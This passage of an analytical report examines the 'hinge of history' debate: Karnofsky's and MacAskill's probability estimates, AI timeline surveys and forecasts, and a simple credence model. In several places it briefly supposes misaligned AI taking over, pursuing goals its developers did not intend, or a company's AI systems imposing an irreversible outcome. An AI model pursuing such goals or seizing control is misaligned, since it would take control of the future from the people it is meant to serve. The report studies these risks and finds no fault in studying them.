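In the same post, Karnofsky says he is claiming a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another". A footnote links this figure to two further estimates. If transformative AI arrives this century, he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon no longer control the world. If that happens, he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that whoever or whatever is in charge will be able to create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years.

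The steps correspond to the two senses he gives the phrase in a separate note on his blog, Cold Takes.

- The most important century for humanity, because during it humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. Two-thirds times one half is a third.
- The most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because it starts a civilisation that spreads across the stars with its values locked in. Another half brings the figure to a sixth.

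He also uses the phrase more loosely, to describe how large the changes ahead could be, and gives no probability for that sense. The two products, about 33% and 17%, are close to the ends of his 15% to 30% range. Both are minimums because he says "at least" at each step, so his range is slightly conservative.

Neither sense is the same as the hinge hypothesis. Karnofsky's arithmetic doesn't measure whether one more unit of resources does more good now than it would at another time, and the result would be the same if nobody could influence the transition at all. In his summary, he does say that people today could affect huge numbers of future people if they can "make sense of the situation enough to find helpful actions", which he calls a big "if". Converting 15% to 30% into a probability for the hinge hypothesis requires multiplying by the chance that people can find such actions, and then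 by the chance that no other century offers better opportunities. Also, if transformative AI arrives in 2095, a transition that comes "soon afterward" could fall in the next century.

### Does the claim need extraordinary evidence?

Karnofsky said the argument from priors came close to capturing his own biggest past hesitation. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. MacAskill gave each century the same chance of being the most influential, which would put this century's chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The chance would be less than one in ten million if civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky had suggested it might.

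He replied that this century already looks unusual, even before considering the details of AI. Like Ord and Shlegeris, he pointed to how early we live and how small past populations were. He added that people have developed programmable computers and space probes within only 10,000 years of civilisation. He thought it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to start within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of starting within the next 100 centuries. Either way, the chance for any one century is about one in 1,000.

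Karnofsky admitted that one in 1,000 was still about 100 times too low for his purposes. The gap is somewhat larger, because raising that probability to between 15% and 30% takes a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430.

He offered further facts to close the gap. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and science has plausibly advanced more in the last five centuries than in all the others. Growth at the present rate can't last more than about another 80 centuries. He left readers to judge how much each fact should count, but the last can be roughly quantified. If the galaxy-wide civilisation were certain to start while growth is still fast, and equally likely to start in any of those 80 centuries, the chance of it starting in this century would be 1.25%, and the remaining Bayes factor would be only 14 to 34.

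The weak point is the word "certain". A critic of the series complained that Karnofsky used his point about growth only to make our time feel special, and never argued from it that fast-growing centuries are more likely to produce transformative AI. That describes the post fairly, but the missing argument isn't hard to supply. Research and investment produce new technology, and a fast-growing world has more of both.

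He would need a smaller update if he started from the Open Philanthropy report's 20% probability of AGI by 2100. Combined with his two later steps, it gives 10% for the first sense of "most important" and 5% for the second, so a Bayes factor of about 4 would be enough to reach his own figures. But neither later step has a track record. A reader who starts from MacAskill's prior will say that at least one of the 50% probabilities for those steps must be far too high, and nothing in the history of AI research can show otherwise.

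Karnofsky considered other reasons for thinking the claim too wild, including that world growth has been steady at a few percent a year for as long as anyone can remember. This made him sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier, but he thought the longer record showed a different pattern. The researcher David Roodman had fitted a model to the whole of economic history for Open Philanthropy, and it projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Roodman warned that the model did not handle an event as sudden as the industrial revolution well, and he wanted people to read the projection loosely, as making an upswing somewhat more plausible. If Garfinkel is right about the early data, the projection deserves even less weight.

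Another objection was that AI enthusiasts have always said the breakthrough is near. Karnofsky drew on a history of such predictions, which found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers have often exaggerated it. The second wave, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks. The record shows one period of overconfidence, which is some reason for caution, rather than the long string of failed forecasts that people tend to imagine.

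The broadest objection is that very many people have believed their own cause was the most important in the world, and nearly all were wrong. A commenter on MacAskill's post noted that Wikipedia's list of millenarian movements, groups that expect a total transformation of the world, consists of religious cults plus belief in an AI intelligence explosion. The commenter thought the real question was whether the belief about AI has the same causes as the cults or comes from ordinary secular scholarship.

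Karnofsky distrusted objections this general because some people will presumably live in the most important century, and such reasoning would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. But a rule that is wrong for one century in 10,000 and right for all the others is very accurate, which makes it hard to fault as a guide to belief. His point works better as advice about action. If being wrong in that one century would do far more harm than a false alarm in any other, people should be willing to prepare for something they consider unlikely.

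### Too vague to test?

The same critic's main charge was that the thesis is too vague to refute. Karnofsky at first says only that this "could" be the most important century, and he gives the probability of 15% to 30% later, in the middle of an argument about something else. He offers no measure for comparing the importance of two centuries. His first definition also contains part of his case, since it says that the century is the most important *due to* humans losing their place as the main force in events. A reader who agrees with some of the series can therefore think they agree with the thesis, whatever they take it to be.

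The critic also objected to Karnofsky's remark that it makes little difference "in the scheme of things" whether expansion into the galaxy begins this century or in 100,000 years. Karnofsky reasoned that even the later date would put us in an extraordinary era, the brief period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up. This is true, and it makes his forecast seem less uniquely strange. But a delay of 1,000 centuries matters when the claim is about a particular century, and it matters to a donor deciding whether to spend or save.

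A third complaint was about uncertainty. Karnofsky argued that we should be open to very disruptive change over several decades, and the critic answered that an uncertain date could turn out to be later as easily as earlier. Each argument is right for some starting estimates. Someone who was sure that transformative AI would take 500 years would give it almost no chance this century. If they became unsure and thought it might take anything from 50 to 5,000 years, with each doubling of the wait equally likely, they would have to allow a 10% chance that it takes less than 80. For someone who starts with a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, more uncertainty would normally lower the estimate.

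The critic also objected to the number of steps in the argument, borrowing a point from Philip Trammell. When a conclusion depends on many plausible steps, different readers may reject different ones. With five steps and a 20% chance that a reader rejects any given one, about 67% of readers will reject the conclusion. Yet 80% of readers accept each step, so believers can always tell a sceptic that most people disagree with that particular objection. Trammell advises treating the widespread disbelief as evidence against the conclusion, even when each separate reason for disbelief looks mistaken. Vivid detail makes the problem worse because it makes a story feel more likely, although adding details can only lower its probability.

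Karnofsky's figures already partly account for this. Each of his probabilities is conditional on the step before, and multiplying them reduces two-thirds to a sixth. Someone who doubts the second step can give it 20% instead of 50%, which lowers the result to about 7%.

The published replies to the critic were mostly about tone. One reader objected that Karnofsky had said only that he tried to examine strange ideas rigorously, not that the posts themselves would be as rigorous as possible, and that blog posts aren't academic papers. The critic thought this let Karnofsky take credit for long and careful study while excusing loose writing. In a sense, Karnofsky had already answered the critic by saying that if his general picture was right but this turned out not to be the most important century, he would still think the idea behind the series was "importantly right".

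The charge of vagueness applies more to the ranking of centuries than to the forecasts of AI, which events can check. Karnofsky's forecast for 2060 was 50% and the Open Philanthropy report's was 13%, ignoring the difference between transformative AI and AGI. If the technology has arrived by then, the evidence will favour Karnofsky's forecast by a factor of nearly 4, and if it hasn't, the evidence will favour the report's by a factor of about 1.7. But nobody alive in 2060 will be able to check whether the civilisation that follows is stable for billions of years.

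## 2020 to 2026: how MacAskill and others revised their views

Karnofsky put AI at the centre of his argument in 2021, not long after MacAskill had become less impressed by the arguments about it. *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020) records MacAskill's views in January 2020, four months after his post. It is an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded. When he returned as a guest in 2022 and 2025, he said quite different things about AI.

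### What the 0.1% to 1% left out

In the 2020 interview, MacAskill described how a dictator could lock in his values without AI, by raising 1,000 clones of himself and making the most loyal one his successor. Wiblin said such technology made the present century look more pivotal, and joked that it would raise MacAskill's estimate "to 0.1%". MacAskill answered that he had reached 0.1% to 1% from outside-view arguments alone, such as how early we live and how fast the economy is growing. He wasn't sure how much to add for inside-view arguments, such as the scenario in which a superintelligence determines the rest of history, but said his estimate was still below 10% with them included.

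His overall credence in early 2020 could therefore have been almost anything up to 10%, so it is hard to say how much his view has changed since. Reaching 20% takes a Bayes factor of about 50 if he started at 0.5%, but less than 3 if he started at 8%.

He also no longer thought the prior mattered so much, since a longer future lowers the prior but makes our early position stronger evidence. People still had to settle how much to update on that evidence. He gave an example of evidence that would be strong enough for anyone, far stronger than what existed in 2020: you are president of the United States, someone has built AGI, and it is ready for your instructions.

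Wiblin thought 0.1% to 1% was too low and guessed that people would end up nearer 10%. He suggested that Shulman's points about early centuries might justify a prior of one in 1,000, which evidence about the present could raise to about 10%. That update requires a Bayes factor of 111, only slightly more than the 100 MacAskill had allowed in his post, so nearly all of the difference between their estimates came from their priors.

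MacAskill still thought people in the past would have done better to pass their money forward than to spend it. By Ord's figures, AI is about 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, so a donor in the 1950s who chose nuclear security would have missed most of the danger. MacAskill's main doubt was about fascism and Stalinism. He thought their rise mattered more than the invention of nuclear weapons, because an ideology only has to survive until some later event locks it in. Someone who could have opposed them early might have had a great deal of influence.

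### Faster growth, but perhaps less influence

In a 2019 comment, Paul Christiano put the probability of another economic revolution in the next century at "certainly >10%". MacAskill disputed the "certainly" but said his own estimate was something like 10%.

They disagreed more about whether to measure the time between revolutions by economic growth, as Christiano did. MacAskill thought that a change in climate might have triggered farming, and that culture and institutions probably determined when the industrial revolution happened. If so, past growth is little help in predicting when the next revolution will come. He also suspected that technological progress was slowing down, as the economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*.

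Even if growth sped up, MacAskill wasn't sure that this would give altruists more influence. His example was the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. It hardly matters which format wins if discs replace tapes a few years later, but if technology stops advancing, people may use the worse one for thousands of years. A patient altruist might also do well in a stagnant age, because other people would be seeking quick returns and long-term projects would be cheap.

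This argument works for video formats, but it assumes that something new will always undo the last choice. A technology that made lock-in possible would end that process. MacAskill accepted this later in the interview, saying that a new growth mode would make lock-in technology considerably more likely.

### From 20% to 1%

In *Ask Me Anything!*, a forum thread he opened three weeks before the hinge post, MacAskill (2019) said he had lowered his estimate of existential risk this century from something like 20% to less than 1%. In the interview, he explained that the 20% had never really been his own estimate. He had been deferring to Ord, then decided to work the question out for himself because he was writing a book about it. He gave four reasons for expecting a figure between 0.1% and 1%.

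- He wouldn't put the risk over the past century above 0.1%, and he assumed that the future would resemble the past.
- Governments have an enormous incentive to keep their citizens alive. A one-point rise in the risk of extinction costs a country of 300 million people 3 million lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, avoiding it is worth $30 trillion, even to a government that cares nothing for foreigners or future generations.
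- People tolerate everyday risks of death, such as driving, of perhaps 0.1% to 1%, and he thought societies were usually too cautious about new technology.
- Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about 0.5% to a catastrophe that kills more than 95% of people by 2100, and killing everyone is much harder.

He expected about 90% of the remaining risk to come in wartime, when countries do things that are plainly against their own interests.

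Wiblin thought it overconfident to be 99% sure of getting through such a chaotic period. When MacAskill asked him to set AI aside, he found the figure very plausible, but he thought AI alone had more than a 1% chance of killing everyone or taking decisions away from humans.

MacAskill's reasons are weakest for AI. The past century had no machines capable of taking over, so its safety record is little evidence about them. The argument from self-interest works only if people recognise the danger in time. In the forum thread, he had compared AI to a bomb that might blow up everyone at the company designing it if they built it badly. He put the chance of this at less than 1%, even if the company was racing a competitor. But engineers know a good deal about how bombs fail, and the worry about advanced AI is that its designers might not find the fault until it was too late.

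He also gave his figure for existential risk, but argued mostly about how hard it is to kill everyone. An existential catastrophe could leave people alive. In a forum comment, MacAskill says that in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, the human species survives and the AI still spreads to the stars. On that view, AI safety is about who guides the future, and someone can think extinction is very unlikely but still believe that people today have enormous influence.

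### Why AI stood out less

In the forum thread, MacAskill gave less than a 10% chance to a medium or fast takeoff in the next century, such as AI causing the world economy to double in six months. His best guess was that AI would continue the two-century trend of automation without starting a new growth mode. He expected AI systems to stay narrow, because general-purpose tools are usually worse at each job than specialised ones. That expectation now looks wrong, since the leading AI systems use the same model to write, program and do mathematics.

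A reader asked MacAskill whether he doubted that transformative AI would come this century or that it would cause extinction. He replied that he thought it very likely wouldn't come, and that if it did, it very likely wouldn't cause extinction. He declined to give numbers because he didn't want to anchor himself. In an interview, he called short timelines "probably going to be quite unlikely", but again gave no probability for human-level AI. He recalled that some people in 2017 had predicted human-level AI within five years, and said those predictions weren't looking great.

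MacAskill had once placed a lot of weight on the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), but he now thought it had gone out of date almost as soon as it appeared. The book spends four pages on deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent progress in AI. In Bostrom's scenario, people give a command to an extremely powerful agent, which carries it out literally and disastrously. MacAskill pointed out that developers start with a weak system and train it gradually, so they can watch how it behaves and turn it off. He also thought an absurdly literal reading of commands was less likely because machine learning had turned out to be quite good at fuzzy concepts. Ben Garfinkel, who had questioned the evidence for hyperbolic growth, no longer found the book's central argument compelling either, though he still considered AI safety a high priority.

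Many safety researchers had meanwhile moved on to other arguments. Christiano expected AI systems to gain power gradually while pursuing measurable goals that didn't quite match what people wanted. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried that a trained system might end up with goals other than those its developers had rewarded. MacAskill said that without such arguments, AI might only be as important as electricity or steel, and "steel isn't an existential risk". He allowed that the new arguments might be good, but he wanted more than "a couple of blog posts" before changing his view much.

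Wiblin replied that such a transformative technology could be dangerous in several ways, so it wasn't suspicious that people had got the first one wrong. That seems fair, but listing possible dangers doesn't show how likely any of them is, so the burden of proof stays where MacAskill put it.

### 2022: a third of the way to an explosion

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022. The main text has no explicit AI timeline, but an endnote gives his probabilities for this century. He put 35% on technological stagnation, which he considered the most likely course, and about 30% on faster-than-exponential growth, perhaps because of AI. He put about 3% on a takeover by misaligned AI.

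If AI accounts for nearly all of the faster growth, and an AI takeover is counted separately, MacAskill's estimates imply roughly a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100. That is half of Karnofsky's figure, but well above the chance of about 10% that MacAskill gave a new growth mode two years earlier. His 3% for an AI takeover alone is more than he had allowed for all existential risks together in 2019. The categories don't match exactly, but he had clearly raised his estimates before his better-known change of mind in 2025.

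Others revised their views in the same direction, including Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith first estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI by 2070, but by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours before the book came out, MacAskill put more emphasis on whose values would shape the future. Some people think that if researchers got AI to do what its owners want, it wouldn't matter much who the owners were, because anyone with that much intelligence at their disposal would reason their way to roughly the right values. Others think it would matter enormously whether the owner was a decent person or Kim Jong-un.

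MacAskill's research on the abolition of slavery had made him more sympathetic to the idea that values depend on contingent events. The British slave trade was booming when Britain abolished it, and he thought it at least credible that without one particular campaign, abolition would have taken far longer or never happened. If moral progress is that fragile, people who can shape a society's values just before those values are locked in have a lot of influence.

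By August, he was telling 80,000 Hours that AI could be "among the most important inventions ever" and pivotal for civilisation's long-run course. He said that if AI took over research and development, thousands of years of technological progress might fit into a lifetime, and one company, one country or the AI systems themselves might gain control. This is close to the scenario he had discounted in 2020, though he still thought stagnation more likely than explosive progress.

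### 2025: "wrong(ish)"

MacAskill's 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours has a section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". By then he had reorganised his work around AI. He took "really quite seriously" the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and took the idea of an intelligence explosion soon afterwards even more seriously. Wiblin asked him how he now viewed his earlier scepticism about the hinge of history.

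MacAskill began with track records. Since writing his argument, he had informally compared the predictions of outside-view and inside-view reasoning, and he thought that certain inside-view forecasters he knew had "consistently" been right. They took the exponential spread of COVID seriously in early 2020, when it implied that ordinary life was about to stop. They also made good predictions about vaccine timing, solar power and the effects of scaling up AI models. Some had bet money on their views and far outperformed the market.

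MacAskill wished he had run this test more formally. He named successes of inside-view reasoning but no failures, such as the predictions in 2017 that human-level AI would arrive within five years. He also dated his argument to 2017, though he published it in September 2019. This matters a little because he already knew about the AI progress of 2017 to 2019 when he settled on 0.1% to 1%, so that progress can't count as new evidence against his estimate.

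MacAskill himself noted that superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting competitions, don't share many of his new views. They tend to expect broad trends to continue. Their disagreement is a problem for an argument that relies on track records.

His next reason was that the evidence about AI itself had improved. Researchers now had benchmarks of how well AI could do machine learning research, the ability most relevant to an intelligence explosion, and AI models were doing pretty well on them. There were also well-documented trends in the computing power used for training and in the efficiency of algorithms. In 2019 he had complained that the case for the hinge consisted of informal arguments without data or trends to extrapolate. The new evidence answers that complaint only on the question of when powerful AI will arrive, since no benchmark measures whether the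 result will be permanent or whether a donor can change it.

MacAskill then argued that investment in AI was going from a tiny share of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. If spending on AI started at 0.5% of the economy and tripled every year, it would reach 40% after four years and exceed the whole economy after five, so the tripling would have to stop. While such rapid growth lasts, progress towards AGI should be unusually fast, and he concluded that the next five or ten years "really are a special time".

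MacAskill had made a similar argument in his chapter, where he said the present 10,000 years are unusual because growth can't continue forever. The new version narrows the unusual period to a decade. He had already noticed the boom in AI inputs in 2020, when he told Wiblin and Harris that if people were ever going to focus on AI, it should be while the inputs were growing so fast. The argument also implies that if the boom ends without producing AGI, progress will probably slow down, and AGI could then take much longer than the boom would suggest.

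MacAskill didn't give a new probability for the hinge hypothesis when he described his reversal, and he didn't say that this is probably the most influential century ever. His reasons support shorter timelines more directly than they support the hypothesis. But they also make the story he had discounted more believable, and since that story was his main example of how the hypothesis could be true, his credence in the hypothesis should rise too.

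### A century of progress in a decade

In the same interview, MacAskill explained *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. Its central claim is that AI will drive at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill thought it might be much more, perhaps even 1,000 years' worth.

To show what this would be like, he imagined the progress from 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, while people thought and decided at their normal speed. Only three months would have passed between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day instead of 13 days. According to MacAskill, Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, said the Americans would probably have acted much more aggressively if they had had about 24 hours to decide.

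Some fields would speed up much less than others. Mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, so they could advance very quickly. New drugs would still have to go through human trials, and an ideal study of how childhood diet affects lifespan would still take about 70 years. MacAskill expected companies to start relying on AI advisers well before governments did, which could leave governments struggling to keep up when they most needed help.

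A fast decade doesn't by itself make this the most influential century. Suppose the most influential time is equally likely to fall in any 100 years' worth of technological progress. If one decade of this century contained 100 years of progress and the other nine were ordinary, the century would contain 190 years' worth, and a credence of 0.5% that it is the most influential would rise only to about 1%. If the fast decade contained 1,000 years of progress, the credence would rise to about 5%. Even that increase disappears if later centuries are just as fast, because each of them would then be just as likely to be the most influential. A much higher credence requires believing that something in the fast decade will be permanent.

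Donors also need to know which problems can wait. The paper considers the objection that people should leave most problems to an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people want, because it would be far better at solving them. MacAskill agrees about many problems but not all. The exceptions bear on whether this century is the hinge of history, because someone has to deal with them before such help exists. He also thinks the world is doing very little to prepare, which by Shulman's argument makes each extra unit of resources achieve more.

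However, MacAskill's definition of influence includes knowing what to do, so people's limited knowledge today is a reason to think the present is less influential. He opened the 2025 interview by admitting that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He hopes early research can help answer that question. When he attended seminars on Bostrom's book in 2012 and 2013, he found them frustrating because he thought such speculation would never have much effect. He now says he was wrong, because the ideas have shaped how people talk about AI. It is harder to tell whether they have made the future better.

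## 2019 to 2026: how much shorter AI timelines can raise the estimate

MacAskill changed his view while most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive were moving earlier. The hinge hypothesis, however, is about how much good an extra unit of resources can do now compared with other times. An earlier date might therefore raise someone's credence in the hypothesis a lot or hardly at all, and in some cases should lower it, depending on what they already believed and what they expect to happen once AI arrives.

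### How the forecasts moved

The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't reflect anything that has happened since.

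AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, gives the 50% date for this as 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. It is now 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, yet the date for occupations is 56 years later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The gap matters for the hinge hypothesis because the date for tasks implies that such AI is much more likely than not by 2100, while the date for occupations implies a probability close to 50%.

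In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 forecast when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it does. Without assuming that it happens before 2100, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

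The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects powerful AI much sooner. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a year-by-year scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. While they were writing it, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By about the start of 2026, his median for automating coding alone was late 2029. He and his colleague Eli Lifland then moved their medians for automated coding earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

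| Forecaster | Event | Median date (when forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided | 2061 (2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) |
| The same | Machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (2024) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (spring 2026) |
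| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition (spring 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion | 2027 (mid-2024), 2028 (April 2025) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Late 2029 (about January 2026), mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | The same | Early 2032 (about January 2026), mid-2030 (April 2026) |
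| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher: an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | End of 2028 (August 2026), 2027 (November 2026) |
| Lifland | The same | About 2030 (before November 2026), 2027 (November 2026) |

Some of these forecasts are about what is technically possible. AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that science continues without disruption, and the latest AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

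The simplest model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published in August, shows how such dates are calculated. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies work twice as fast, a gain of 1 on top of their normal speed. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to engineers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

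The starting figure is hard to measure. A survey of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggested they were working four times as fast, while one study found gains of only 4% to 20%. Kokotajlo treated 4% as roughly a lower bound. If the true gain were that small, the same calculation would give about spring 2030.

In November the group's forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's work.

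The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which fits the AI Futures estimate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

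The group then reran the model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 speed-up. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of just 1.2 in May, because histories that fit both figures tend to have slower growth.

METR was much less certain than these dates suggest. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the overall acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that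 the report "is missing too much".

In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He thought many people were only now catching up with what AI companies had been saying for months. Because so many of these forecasters updated on the same report, their agreement in November adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

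### From arrival to influence

A person's credence in the hinge hypothesis can be written as T × D × I × L + R. This formula is an illustration made for this report, not a published model, and the values below are invented to show how it works.

- T is the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2100.
- D is the probability that it settles the long-run future, if it arrives.
- I is the probability that people can knowingly affect how it does so, given both of those.
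- L is the probability that no other century offers more influence per unit of resources, given all of the above.
- R is the remainder, for every other way this century could be the most influential, such as a nuclear war that people could have prevented.

With T at Karnofsky's two-thirds and D, I and L at 0.5 each, the estimate is about 8%, leaving out R. If shorter timelines raise T to 0.9, the estimate rises to about 11%. Even certainty that AI will arrive would raise it to only 12.5%.

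Raising T from 0.67 to 0.9 takes a Bayes factor of about 4.5, which is stronger evidence than a randomised trial provides when it just reaches significance. But this evidence raises the odds of the hinge hypothesis by a factor of only 1.4, because if AI arrives, we would expect the same benchmark scores whether or not this century is the most influential.

Raising a credence from 1% to 30% requires a Bayes factor of about 42. Shorter timelines alone can't raise it that much for someone who already put T at 0.67, because T can't exceed 1, so increasing it can multiply their credence by at most 1.5. With the other factors fixed and no remainder, they would have to start with T at about 3% or lower.

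The effect is much larger for someone who used to doubt that AI would arrive at all. If T is 0.1 and the other three factors are 0.5, the credence is 1.3%, and raising T to 0.9 multiplies it by nine, to 11%. MacAskill was roughly in this position. In 2020 he put the chance of a new growth mode in the next century at about 10%, and his figures in 2022 implied about a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100. If these are the values of T and the other factors stay at 0.5, the credence rises from 1.3% to 4.2%. Much of his change of mind could therefore come from timelines alone, while the same news should have barely affected Karnofsky.

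Superforecasters are closer to Karnofsky's position. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI, under their own definition, by 2100. Their median year if it happens was 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by then. The events aren't identical, but the chance by mid-century seems to have roughly doubled while the chance by 2100 hardly changed. With each of the other factors at 0.5, the superforecasters' credence in the hinge hypothesis would rise from 9.4% to 10%.

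Timelines have so little effect here partly because the estimate covers a whole century. Suppose you keep T at 0.9 but raise your estimate of the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036 from 15% to 60%. Your credence that this is the most influential century stays at 11%, but the part of it that depends on AI arriving by 2036 rises from about 2% to 7.5%. That change matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend money this decade or in the 2060s.

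### What a fast takeoff changes

A fast takeoff can raise D because it turns small leads into large ones. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. At the usual pace of research, the rival can copy most of the leader's progress before it matters. But if the leader automates AI research and speeds it up 20-fold, a six-month lead amounts to ten years of ordinary progress. The leader, or its AI systems, might then be able to impose an outcome that others can't reverse. In a slow takeoff, several countries would have similar systems at each stage, and governments would have time to react to mistakes.

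No survey measures D directly, but two can be used to estimate it roughly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9, an impact comparable to that of agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of something like transformative AI. If only level 10 would settle the long-run future, D is 11 divided by 35, or about 0.3.

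AI Impacts asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18%. With T at 0.8, the median implies a D of at least 0.125. The true value should be higher, because AI could also settle the future in a good way. But the question had no deadline, so some of the 10% may refer to outcomes in later centuries. Both surveys are compatible with the 0.5 in the example, but neither supports a value near 1.

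A fast takeoff also affects L. A commenter on Karnofsky's series pointed out that AI might be followed by many revolutions of similar size before civilisation settles down, which they thought could make it ten times less likely that this century is the most important. Someone replied that AI might well speed up progress enough for a large share of those revolutions to happen this century too, and saw no way to argue for a figure as low as 10%.

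Suppose there are five revolutions left, including the one AI starts, and each is equally likely to offer the best opportunities. If one happens per century, the chance that the best one falls in this century is 20%. If four happen in this century, it is 80%. This argument works only if the revolutions run out at some point, for example because technology gets close to its physical limits. If there are thousands to come, fitting four into this century barely changes the chance.

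Shorter AI timelines shift probability from later centuries to this one, but they don't make it less likely that the most influential time has already passed. The same commenter suggested that the world wars or the Cold War might have been better times to influence AI, since they did much to determine which countries would be powerful when AI arrived. Karnofsky replied that nobody then could have predicted such distant effects. This is a good reply if influence depends partly on knowledge, but it is weaker for the decades after 1950, when Turing and Good were already writing about machine intelligence.

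The following cases leave out R.

| Case | T | D | I | L | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AI will arrive | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| Thinks AI will probably arrive | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.4% |
| The same, after timelines shorten | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.3% |
| Also expects a fast takeoff | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 28.8% |
| Expects a fast takeoff that is hard to steer | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11.5% |
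| The same, with a better century elsewhere more likely | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.8% |

Most of the increase from 8% to 29% comes from D and L. So someone whose estimate has risen that much since 2019 has changed their mind about what happens after AI arrives, as well as when it arrives.

### How fast forecasters expect it to be

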